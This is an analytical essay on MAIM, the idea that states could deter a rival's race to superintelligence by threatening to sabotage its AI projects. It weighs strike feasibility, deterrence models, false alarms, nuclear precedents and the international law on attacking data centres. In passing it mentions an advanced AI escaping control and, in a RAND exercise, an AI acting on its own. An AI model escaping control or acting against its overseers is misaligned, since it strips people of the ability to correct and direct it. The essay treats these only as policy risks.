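Attacks on chip supply cause the longest delays when they happen long before the rival reaches its goal. In the worked illustration, a 90 percent cut in new chips delays a goal two years away by 2.3 years and a goal six months away by 1.6 years. If the country has already installed all the chips it needs, the cut causes no delay. Early attacks also require fewer strikes, because the rival has fewer large data centres. But a government could hardly know years in advance that superintelligence was coming or who would build it.

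Hendrycks, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, has proposed a clearer signal: thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. He expects this phase to last months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage." If he is right, a rival would have time to react. But by then the developer would already have most of the chips it needed, so an attack on fabs would come too late to matter much. The rival would have to strike many data centres instead, and the developer could recover from that kind of attack fastest.

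Late attacks may also achieve less because a developer that expected one could first copy its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its best algorithms to other sites. Forethought worries that even a few days' delay in detecting a secret project might be enough for this. The strike would destroy the machines, but the developer would restart with a more advanced model than anyone else had. Unless the attacker also destroyed the fabs, the developer could buy new machines to run the model on.

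### Different odds for the United States and China

An attack would be harder for China, and China would probably gain less from it. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China, which is close to the actual shares. If China destroyed 90 percent of the American total, the United States would have 7.2 units left and China would be ahead. If both countries had been on course to multiply their compute by 2.5 within a year, and construction stayed on schedule, the United States would overtake China again in less than three weeks. After a year it would have 4.6 times as much compute as China, compared with 7.2 times before the attack.

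American construction would surely suffer some disruption, so three weeks is too short. But the calculation leaves out retaliation, which could easily leave China worse off. If the United States destroyed 90 percent of China's compute in return, the ratio would return to 7.2 to 1. China would also have to reach far more targets, most of them on another continent, and its armed forces are less able to strike at that distance. Destroying TSMC's fabs would slow America's recovery but would also cut off China's supply of smuggled chips. According to the strike model's analysis, a Chinese first strike is almost infeasible.

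The United States would have fewer targets to hit in China and could do more lasting damage. Export controls already make lost chips harder for China to replace, and attacks on SMIC would threaten much of its domestic supply. But outsiders know less about where China keeps its compute, so the United States could be less sure that it had destroyed 90 percent of it. The United States also needs the delay less because it is already ahead. Both countries would run a similar risk of nuclear war, but China would be much less likely to end the American lead than the United States would be to extend it.

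A country with no frontier AI of its own would have less to lose from retaliation against data centres. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot hope to compete. To win a place in negotiations, a nuclear-armed state in that position might also threaten both leading countries' AI projects, and a delay of only a few months could be enough.

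## Would the threat of attack deter a rival?

A threat to sabotage AI projects could work without being carried out if it persuaded a rival to slow down or negotiate. At present, it probably would not persuade the United States or China to give up a project that its leaders considered decisive. Sabotage can delay such a project but is unlikely to end it, and a nuclear-armed victim could retaliate. The threat might still make both governments more willing to negotiate, and much of the debate over MAIM is about whether that benefit justifies the added risk of war.

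### What the threat needs

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear which act would provoke an attack (the red line) and be able to detect when the rival crosses it. It needs the means to respond, and the rival has to believe that it would use them. The rival must also expect that holding back will keep it safe, because otherwise it gains nothing by complying. An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) divides most of these requirements into seven conditions. One is that the penalty must outweigh whatever the rival hopes to gain, which is difficult to achieve if the rival's leaders think the prize is world dominance.

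Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find seven differences, each unfavourable to MAIM or at least doubtful. MAIM's defenders have answered most of these points. The fullest defence is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which appeared in an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. The table lists the objections alongside the replies.

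| What supports nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI improves gradually, so no single event demands a response | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can also deter |
| Visible attacks | States may hide AI projects or misjudge them | Intelligence services already watch, and inspections could follow |
| A known attacker | States can disguise sabotage | The risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
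| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Nobody knows whether a state could still respond after an AI-enabled attack | MAIM relies on acting first and does not need retaliation |
| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild | Today's projects are vulnerable, and protecting them would be slow and costly |
| Weapons that stay under control | An advanced AI might escape control | This danger comes from the race and gives rivals more reason to intervene |
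| Both sides understand the rules | Few governments think in these terms | Their views will change as the stakes become clear |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not have to resemble nuclear deterrence in every respect. But without that comparison, the long nuclear peace is no longer evidence that MAIM would work.

### The red line

Hendrycks's proposed line is fully automated AI research, which a developer would reach gradually. The MIRI essay observes that each new model speeds up human researchers a little more, so a rival would struggle to tell when the research had become fully automated. By the time it was obvious, there might be little time left to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the final stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

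They also argue that a line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly argues that Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

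These comparisons are less useful than they seem. Russia loses little by keeping its jets out of NATO airspace, and no state routinely needs to attack a power grid. But an AI company approaches the red line by improving its products, so a vague threat would either restrain much profitable and harmless work or have little effect on any of it.

The MIRI essay would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. A foreign government could see such a violation long before the AI became dangerous. But both countries would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a limit low enough to be safe might rule out campuses that companies have already built.

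The essay also identifies a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that the threat of sabotage will force rivals to accept inspections. A state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and inspections are supposed to let it detect them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move on to inspections later. That sequence is plausible, but states would have to rely on their least accurate information while they are still learning how a rival will react.

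### The means and the will

In an early critique of MAIM for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the basic threat is credible. Mazarr later summarised their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In the strike model described earlier, hitting only several dozen targets causes a delay of a few years, though that count may be too low. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals could steal from poorly secured developers or block the supply of chips, so they would not have to reach every data centre.

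War games give the critics some support. The MIRI essay describes games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. Its writer, who took part, had not yet seen a game in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he warns that his sample is small.

A state may also have the means to attack but be afraid to use them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to solve this problem by letting them begin with low-risk acts. It only partly does so, because the sabotage that a rival would readily believe they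 would carry out is the kind that does the least damage.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes a bid for dominance than an attempt to stop one. They expect governments to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may well change their minds, but they would all have to do so in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and some of them will not have heard of it.

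China might also not want to threaten anyone. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, suggests in the Perry World House collection that China could let the United States reach AGI first, then copy its work and try to make better use of it. China would then prioritise espionage, and sabotage would be counterproductive. Mazarr finds that Chinese experts do not currently see a decisive defeat approaching.

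### What the rival would gain by stopping

Rehman and colleagues object that the threat may give a rival little reason to stop. A state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that winning the race is worth W to a state, stopping is worth S, and racing and then suffering sabotage brings a loss of L. The threat deters the state only if the chance of sabotage is above

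(W − S) / (W + L)

The table uses W = 100 and made-up values for the rest.

| Consequences | S | L | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage ends the project | 0 | 10 | 91% |
| The same, but a state that stops gets a favourable agreement | 40 | 10 | 55% |
| Sabotage and heavy further punishment | 0 | 110 | 48% |
| Nuclear destruction | 0 | 10,000 | 1% |

The threat of sabotage alone won't deter the state unless its project is almost certain to fail. If the attack would only delay the project, even certain sabotage might not deter it. Threatening further punishment is more effective but also makes war more likely, as the MIRI essay warns. In this example, an agreement that rewards restraint is nearly as effective without that risk, provided the state trusts the other side to keep its word.

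Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might race anyway, but think the threat would still be useful. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. They add that a rival that hardened its sites and refused to talk would confirm its hostile intentions. That inference is dangerous because a frightened government might do the same in self-defence.

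Delaney thinks a deal is possible because a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI. He puts a 70 percent probability on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

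That figure is a poor guide to deterrence in the strict sense, because it covers cases in which China has attacked. The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The calculation leaves out a threat convincing enough to work without an attack, though Delaney does consider that possibility, noting that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

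### How an attack on data centres differs from a nuclear strike

A nuclear first strike is tempting only if it might destroy the enemy's own nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the game theory of the AGI race, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify one:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of attacking. With I = 2 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth about 113 to justify an attack if the chance of success is 90 percent, and 1,004 if it is 50 percent. As π approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit. Submarines that can survive a first strike therefore protect both sides, since neither has a reason to attack.

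The paper argues that nothing comparable restrains an AGI race. It claims that once one state controls an AGI, the other can no longer retaliate, so waiting doesn't make the other state safer. This argument assumes that AGI could defeat nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, doubts that it could, because a state would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher without ever being able to rehearse the operation, and its opponent could use decoys or deliver bombs by other routes. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has much less to fear from falling behind in AI, and much less reason to sabotage a rival.

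An attack on data centres gains the attacker time but leaves the victim's nuclear weapons and most of its armed forces untouched, so the victim can still respond at any level it chooses. The attacker has to hope that the victim will choose restraint, whereas a nuclear attacker would hope to destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. As the last row of the table above shows, nuclear retaliation is so terrible that even a small chance of it can deter, while a delay of a year or two has to be close to certain to deter a rival.

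Bombing a rival's data centres does not stop it from bombing yours, so there is less pressure to strike first than between two air forces with their planes on open runways. The remaining pressure comes from fear of the rival's progress. Mazarr still thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, because it would make striking first a normal instrument of policy. During the Cold War, neither side could profit from doing so.

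### Covert sabotage and uncertain blame

The attacker is obvious in a large missile strike, but may not be in a cyberattack or in sabotage by hired criminals. Mueller points out that this uncertainty weakens deterrence by punishment, because a victim can't confidently punish an unknown attacker. In a crisis exercise at RAND, participants advising on a major cyberattack favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own, so they wanted to identify the culprit quickly.

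Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. This is true of the general risk, but their escalation ladder is also meant to warn the rival that worse will follow. A covert attack is a poor way to give that warning. Engineers might mistake it for a cooling fault and carry on, or suspect sabotage but blame the wrong country.

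A third state could exploit the confusion. Russia, for example, might sabotage an American project and leave the United States to suspect China. Fearon sees a possible benefit in digital uncertainty, which may make governments slightly more cautious. A government that can't be sure its own systems are free of enemy tampering will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack.

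### False alarms

A state watching its rival can miss a real breakthrough or see one that isn't there. Jason Ross Arnold describes both errors in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might notice China buying large numbers of advanced chips and conclude that China was about to win the race, when it was only expanding a national cloud service. Or the United States might watch the chips closely and overlook a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

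False alarms would be common even with good intelligence if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of crossing the red line in any year. Intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of crossings but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. When they report a crossing, they would be right only 32 percent of the time.

The strike condition can be used to calculate how sure a government should be that an alarm is real before it attacks. In the earlier example, an attack with an 80 percent chance of success brought a benefit of 16 at a cost of 12. If an attack on a harmless project brings no benefit, the government should attack only if it is at least 75 percent sure. The more it fears a rival's superintelligence, the weaker the evidence it needs. If it valued each year of delay at 100 instead of 10, it would attack when it was 8 percent sure.

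Rehman and colleagues expect such fears to produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a war but say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports them, arguing that the risk of escalation rises under a deterrence regime but also in an unrestrained race. The regime would probably be temporary too, since better chips and algorithms would keep changing what states had to watch. MAIM's critics would still be right to ask whether making threats explicit adds to the danger, because officials who prepared attack plans could then feel obliged to use them.

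Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because governments would spend less time guessing. But a state that expected sabotage would have good reason to make its project less open, so the threat of attack could reduce the clarity she wants.

### Shared sites and foreign hosts

Even an accurate attack might harm more than its intended target, because a campus that trains a frontier model can also serve hospitals and banks. Delaney warns that the victim may also see the attack as more serious than the attacker intended, since AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, recommends that companies build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that they should also be far from important civilian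 and military infrastructure. This would limit deaths nearby but would not protect distant users who depend on the machines.

Attacking a data centre is more dangerous if the military uses it. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among those that might justify a nuclear response. There is no public evidence that commercial AI campuses support these systems, but a rival could not be certain that they do not. If an attack disabled military systems during a crisis, American commanders might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

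Attacking a superpower's compute in a third country, such as Stargate UAE, would carry less risk than attacking it at home but would also achieve less. The main American projects would continue at home, so the strike would serve mostly as a warning. A weak American response might invite more attacks abroad, while a strong one could start a great-power war over one data centre. The host country would suffer the damage without having much say in the dispute. It might ask for more American protection or decide that American data centres were no longer worth the risk.

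### Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq lost its most obvious source of plutonium, then launched a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. International inspectors did not learn how far that programme had advanced until after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

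Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. According to the MIRI essay, that was probably about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced them within months, but the attack avoided a war, which is the best argument for starting low on the escalation ladder.

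The American debate in the early 1960s about whether to attack China's nuclear programme is the closest parallel, because it concerned a great power. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy asked Soviet leaders whether they would help stop the Chinese bomb, and they were not interested. A State Department study the following year concluded that bombing would delay the programme by a few years at most, and that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than many feared. In late August 1964 American intelligence analysts thought a test unlikely before the end of the year, but China tested a bomb on 16 October.

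Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed it by only months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

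Years of threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and they gave it a reason to build its Fordow plant inside a mountain. Yet American intelligence agencies believed before the 2025 attack that Iran had not decided to make a bomb. The threats may have deterred Iran from taking that last step, while also leading it to protect the earlier stages of its programme. AI development may have no similar last step to deter, because a developer has a superintelligence as soon as it has trained one.

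The comparison also fails in ways that make AI harder to stop. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their programmes depended on a few specialised plants, whereas a country that loses AI chips can buy more from an industry that makes them for ordinary customers. A developer can also copy a model, while a state can only move its enriched uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a formal limit for both countries and provided for inspectors to check it, but AI has no equivalent treaty.

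### Threatening retaliation in advance

The United States could also use deterrence to protect its own data centres. After Iran's first strikes on Amazon, Emily Harding of CSIS proposed that Washington announce it would treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. It would not name the companies, so that the policy could cover many firms without committing the government in every case. She thinks the United States should meet the first attack that tests the policy with "decisive force". She also wants the government to share more intelligence with the companies and to consider insuring them against acts of war if private insurers won't pay.

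Such a declaration would have done little to restrain Iran in March 2026, when the United States was already bombing it. It could have more effect on a state at peace, because it would raise the expected loss from retaliation (r in the strike condition). The promise of decisive force at the first test is the weakest part, because that test might be a cyberattack of unknown origin or damage from a drone aimed at something else. If Washington then held back, the threat would become less believable everywhere. Companies might also build in more dangerous places if they expected the US armed forces to protect them.

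Harding's policy would also undermine MAIM, which depends on the United States tolerating some sabotage without going to war. Wildeford and Delaney describe a stronger version, in which Washington would promise massive retaliation, harden its sites and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Delaney would recommend credible threats of retaliation only to people who would rather see the United States race ahead than accept a balance enforced by sabotage.

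Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he would add better intelligence and protection that lets each country survive an attack and respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and do not try to slow or win the race. Washington would give up relatively little by making such a promise, since the country in the lead has less need to attack. But the promise would be hard to reconcile with the preparations for preventive strikes that Stokes urged the Pentagon to make in September 2026.

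## When is a data centre a lawful target?

International law judges a state's decision to use force separately from its choice of targets, so a state that starts an illegal war can still hit lawful targets, and a state defending itself can still commit a war crime by bombing an unlawful one. A peacetime strike on a rival's AI project would almost certainly be illegal. In wartime, whether a data centre is a lawful target depends on its military use at the time, which outsiders often can't determine.

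### Preventing a future threat by force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, list three exceptions: consent from the state concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51. The Council could not realistically authorise a strike on an American or Chinese project, because both countries have a veto. An attacker would therefore have to claim self-defence.

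Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defence. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions, according to Middle East Eye. The strictest permits force only after an attack has occurred, the second also permits it against an imminent attack, and the broadest permits it against a threat that may not appear for years. He writes that most international lawyers consider the broadest position untenable.

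The classic test of imminence comes from letters about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires that the need to act be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", as quoted by DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the Iran war. Many lawyers no longer apply these words literally. They still expect clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future, as Terry Gill explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025).

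An AI project would fall well short of this. Before the project harmed a rival, the training would have to succeed, the model would have to provide a decisive advantage, and a government would have to decide to attack with it. Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The fear that a developer will lose control of its AI is an even weaker legal basis for a strike, since an accident is not normally an armed attack by a state.

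The best argument for acting early is that a state may have only one chance to stop the danger. Gill rejects it because it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. The United States joined the Security Council's unanimous condemnation of Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor. It said that a country's capacity to destroy another did not by itself justify force (Just Security, *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, 2026). Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor drew little protest, but Israel and Syria had both kept it secret, and Gill does not count other states' silence as support for a new rule.

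Some people who fear superintelligence want to change the rules. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter to let members sabotage or destroy AI hardware anywhere, including in countries that have not joined. Members would generally have to try measures such as sanctions first, explain each attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed. They would promise not to retaliate against one another for these attacks. Members could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but they could not consent for a country that stayed out, and the Charter takes precedence over other treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the paper behind the draft, cites Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent, but that chapter gives the power to authorise force to the Security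 Council, not to individual governments.

States often claim a broader right to use force than most lawyers would accept. In March 2026 the United States justified its attack on Iran partly by citing an "ongoing" armed conflict and decades of Iranian hostility. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany had made a more careful version of the ongoing-conflict argument about Israel's 2025 strikes in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025). They accept that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but think a state already at war may escalate against a growing threat before it becomes imminent. Even if they are right, their argument would not justify a strike by the United States or China on the other, because the two are not at war.

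An attacker might instead hope that other governments would excuse an illegal strike. Gill gives the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo as possible examples of tolerated force. He thinks force can be tolerated only if a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. A strike on an AI project would probably not meet the first condition while the two governments were still discussing AI.

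Cyber sabotage is easier to justify legally. Corn and Jensen argue that most cyber operations do not amount to force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence. The attacker would still have to obey the rule against coercing another state in matters that state is free to decide for itself. They conclude that carefully limited sabotage of AI development might break neither this rule nor the ban on force, though they do not recommend it. Some governments take a stricter view. France, for example, regards intrusions into its computer systems as possible violations of its sovereignty. Even so, the law is another reason for a cautious attacker to start low on the escalation ladder.

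### The test for a military objective

Once a war has begun, the same rules on targets apply to both sides. The central one is Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but lawyers treat its definition of a military objective as binding on every state. The definition has two parts, and a target must satisfy both:

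1. The object must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

A commercial data centre has no military nature, so its status usually depends on its use or purpose. "Use" means its current function, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later, as law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. A commander who relies on purpose needs evidence solid enough to conclude that the enemy's military will use the site, not just that it could. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian, according to *Military objectives*, a guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

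The advantage must also be military. Frightening investors or forcing a government to negotiate does not count, so the economic pressure that Iran sought in the Gulf could not make a data centre a lawful target. The United States takes a broader view of what contributes to military action, including objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Schmitt and most states reject this view because nearly every productive business would qualify. American technology companies would be exposed to attack if an enemy adopted the same reasoning, since their profits and taxes also support a government at war.

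An attack on a lawful target must still meet two further rules. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to verify the target and choose the weapons, tactics and timing that would reduce civilian harm. When a data centre serves both soldiers and civilians, whether an attack meets these rules depends partly on what counts as harm. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt describe two main views on this, one of which has the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as its best-known supporter.

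| Harm from hitting a shared data centre | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed or injured, inside or nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to civilian buildings nearby | Counts | Counts |
| Civilian servers in the same building | Does not count | Counts |
| Foreseeable deaths because a hospital loses its systems | Count | Count |
| Services interrupted without physical harm | Unsettled; inconvenience alone does not count | Unsettled; inconvenience alone does not count |

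If the enemy's military data is also stored elsewhere, destroying one copy brings only a small advantage. Good military backups can therefore make an attack on a shared site harder to justify.

### Sites that do military work

A data centre used only by armed forces is the simplest case. Microsoft, for instance, reserves two cloud regions exclusively for the US Defense Department. The department buys much of its computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a $9 billion contract shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept that an enemy may target a data centre used solely or primarily for military applications, and that a data centre supporting the JWCC is one.

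His second claim is probably too broad. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that a contract does not show that a particular building is a lawful target, because the building must itself serve military action. A centre that stored only the personnel files of the army's civilian park rangers would not qualify. Google says the Pentagon uses its ordinary public cloud as well as isolated networks, so some buildings that support the contract may have mostly civilian customers.

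Commercial sites with a few military customers are harder to judge. No public evidence shows that Amazon's Gulf sites supported American operations, and a Pentagon rule generally requires contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. Klonowska and Schmitt think that any military work in the Gulf was more likely to involve running AI close to the fighting than storing data, because distance adds delay. If the sites did no military work and were not almost certain to do any later, the strikes were unlawful. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes.

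Moffet and Travers (2026) argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. They say even confirmed military use might not have made the strikes lawful, because a drone cannot destroy the military servers in a building and spare the rest. Most lawyers instead regard the whole building as a military objective once any part of it contributes effectively to military action, and consider harm to the civilian part only when assessing proportionality, if at all. Moffet and Travers also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March 2026, but say too little is known to judge those attacks.

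Iran said in July that it hit Amazon in Bahrain in revenge for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear plant, but that would not justify the attack either. The law of war permits reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations, only in narrow circumstances. A state must first give a warning, and other means must have failed. Schmitt explains that a state may direct reprisals only against the country responsible for the violation. An American strike therefore could not justify a reprisal against Bahrain.

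A careful attacker would still struggle to learn what a shared site does. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud systems are often opaque even to the companies that run them. Google executives worried that they would not be able to tell how the Israeli military was using their services. Operators can also move work between sites much faster than a government can gather intelligence. A data centre that was a lawful target could become civilian again within days if the military had left and had no plans to return.

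### Training campuses

The hardest case is a campus that trains a general-purpose model which the military might later use. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran, and Anthropic had trained the model partly at Amazon's Indiana campus. Past training does not make the campus a lawful target, but Kalpouzos thinks the campus could become one if the developer were currently using it to improve a model for military operations, for example by making the model better at classifying objects.

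Whether a model still in training is a lawful target depends on the "purpose" criterion. Schmitt discusses a warehouse of ordinary electronics that a military could use in drones but has not yet bought. He considers it civilian until the military buys the parts or the owner otherwise commits them to military production. By the same reasoning, a model in training would remain civilian if the armed forces were only one possible customer. A firm agreement to supply it for combat would strengthen the attacker's case, but the attacker would still have to show a definite advantage from stopping a model whose abilities nobody yet knew.

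This fits poorly with MAIM, which is based on fear of what a future system might do. An attacker could have a better legal case against a data centre that was already running a less capable model for enemy troops. If a campus both trained and served models, its legal status could depend on the serving, even if the attacker's real concern was the training. But each building would need its own assessment, so military work in one would not make the whole campus a lawful target.

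If a government placed a frontier AI project under military command, an enemy would have a much stronger legal argument for attacking the project's data centres during a war. Pooling a country's surviving chips for a military AI project after an attack would have the same effect.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends treaties or norms that define when models, data, computers and staff become military objectives. Data centre staff are normally civilians, even if the building is a lawful target. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is unclear whether keeping a military AI system running would count.

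### Is data itself an object?

The ban on attacking civilian objects clearly protects a civilian data centre, but experts disagree about whether it also protects the data inside. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, relied on an older commentary that described an object as something visible and tangible, a definition that excludes data. Other scholars, including Kubo Mačák, have argued that data should count as an object.

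The dispute matters most for cyberattacks, because an attacker could erase a bank's records without damaging any machines. It also affects physical strikes, because under the ICRC's approach to shared sites, the attacker would have to weigh the loss of civilian data only if data is an object. Customers in Bahrain permanently lost files that they had stored nowhere else, and under the narrower interpretation, an attacker might not have to consider such a loss in its own right. However, recognising data as an object could also make military files lawful targets in themselves. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that an attacker might then destroy part of a shared data centre to reach them.

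A July paper by UNIDIR (2026) found that governments still disagree about whether data is an object and what counts as an "attack" in cyberspace. The same month, the ICRC urged states to protect data and the computer systems that civilian life depends on. It also asked UN working groups to consider data centres exposed to military operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

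### Sites in neutral states

An army can rent computing power in a country that is not involved in its war. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025. UNIDIR warns that a state wanting to deprive its enemy of such services might feel compelled to strike far outside the war zone, which could draw in new countries.

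The law of neutrality generally forbids attacks on neutral territory, but its main treaty dates from 1907. Under that treaty, a neutral state does not have to stop warring countries from using its commercial telegraph and telephone lines, but those countries may not set up their own military radio stations on its territory. An ordinary cloud service looks more like the telegraph line, and a data centre built for a foreign army looks more like the radio station. If a neutral government fails to stop a prohibited use, some lawyers think the other side may act against that use, but only as a last resort.

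According to Iran Watch, Iran told the Security Council that in the Gulf it would strike only American bases and assets beyond the control of their host states. A commercial data centre subject to Emirati law hardly fits that description. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran's attacks on targets other than American forces started separate armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain. A Chinese strike on Stargate UAE would likewise be a use of force against the Emirates, and a dispute with the United States would not justify it.

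### Would separating military computing protect civilians?

States must take all feasible steps to protect their own civilians from enemy attacks. Moffet and Travers think states must therefore put military and civilian computing in different buildings. UNIDIR leaves the question open. Klonowska and Schmitt stress that the duty covers only what is practicable, and describe three ways to meet it.

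South Korea took the strictest approach by building a data centre for its armed forces alone. North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. A military that needs commercial technology can use self-contained units, which Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If a military has to share a building, it can at least avoid buildings that support hospitals or banks.

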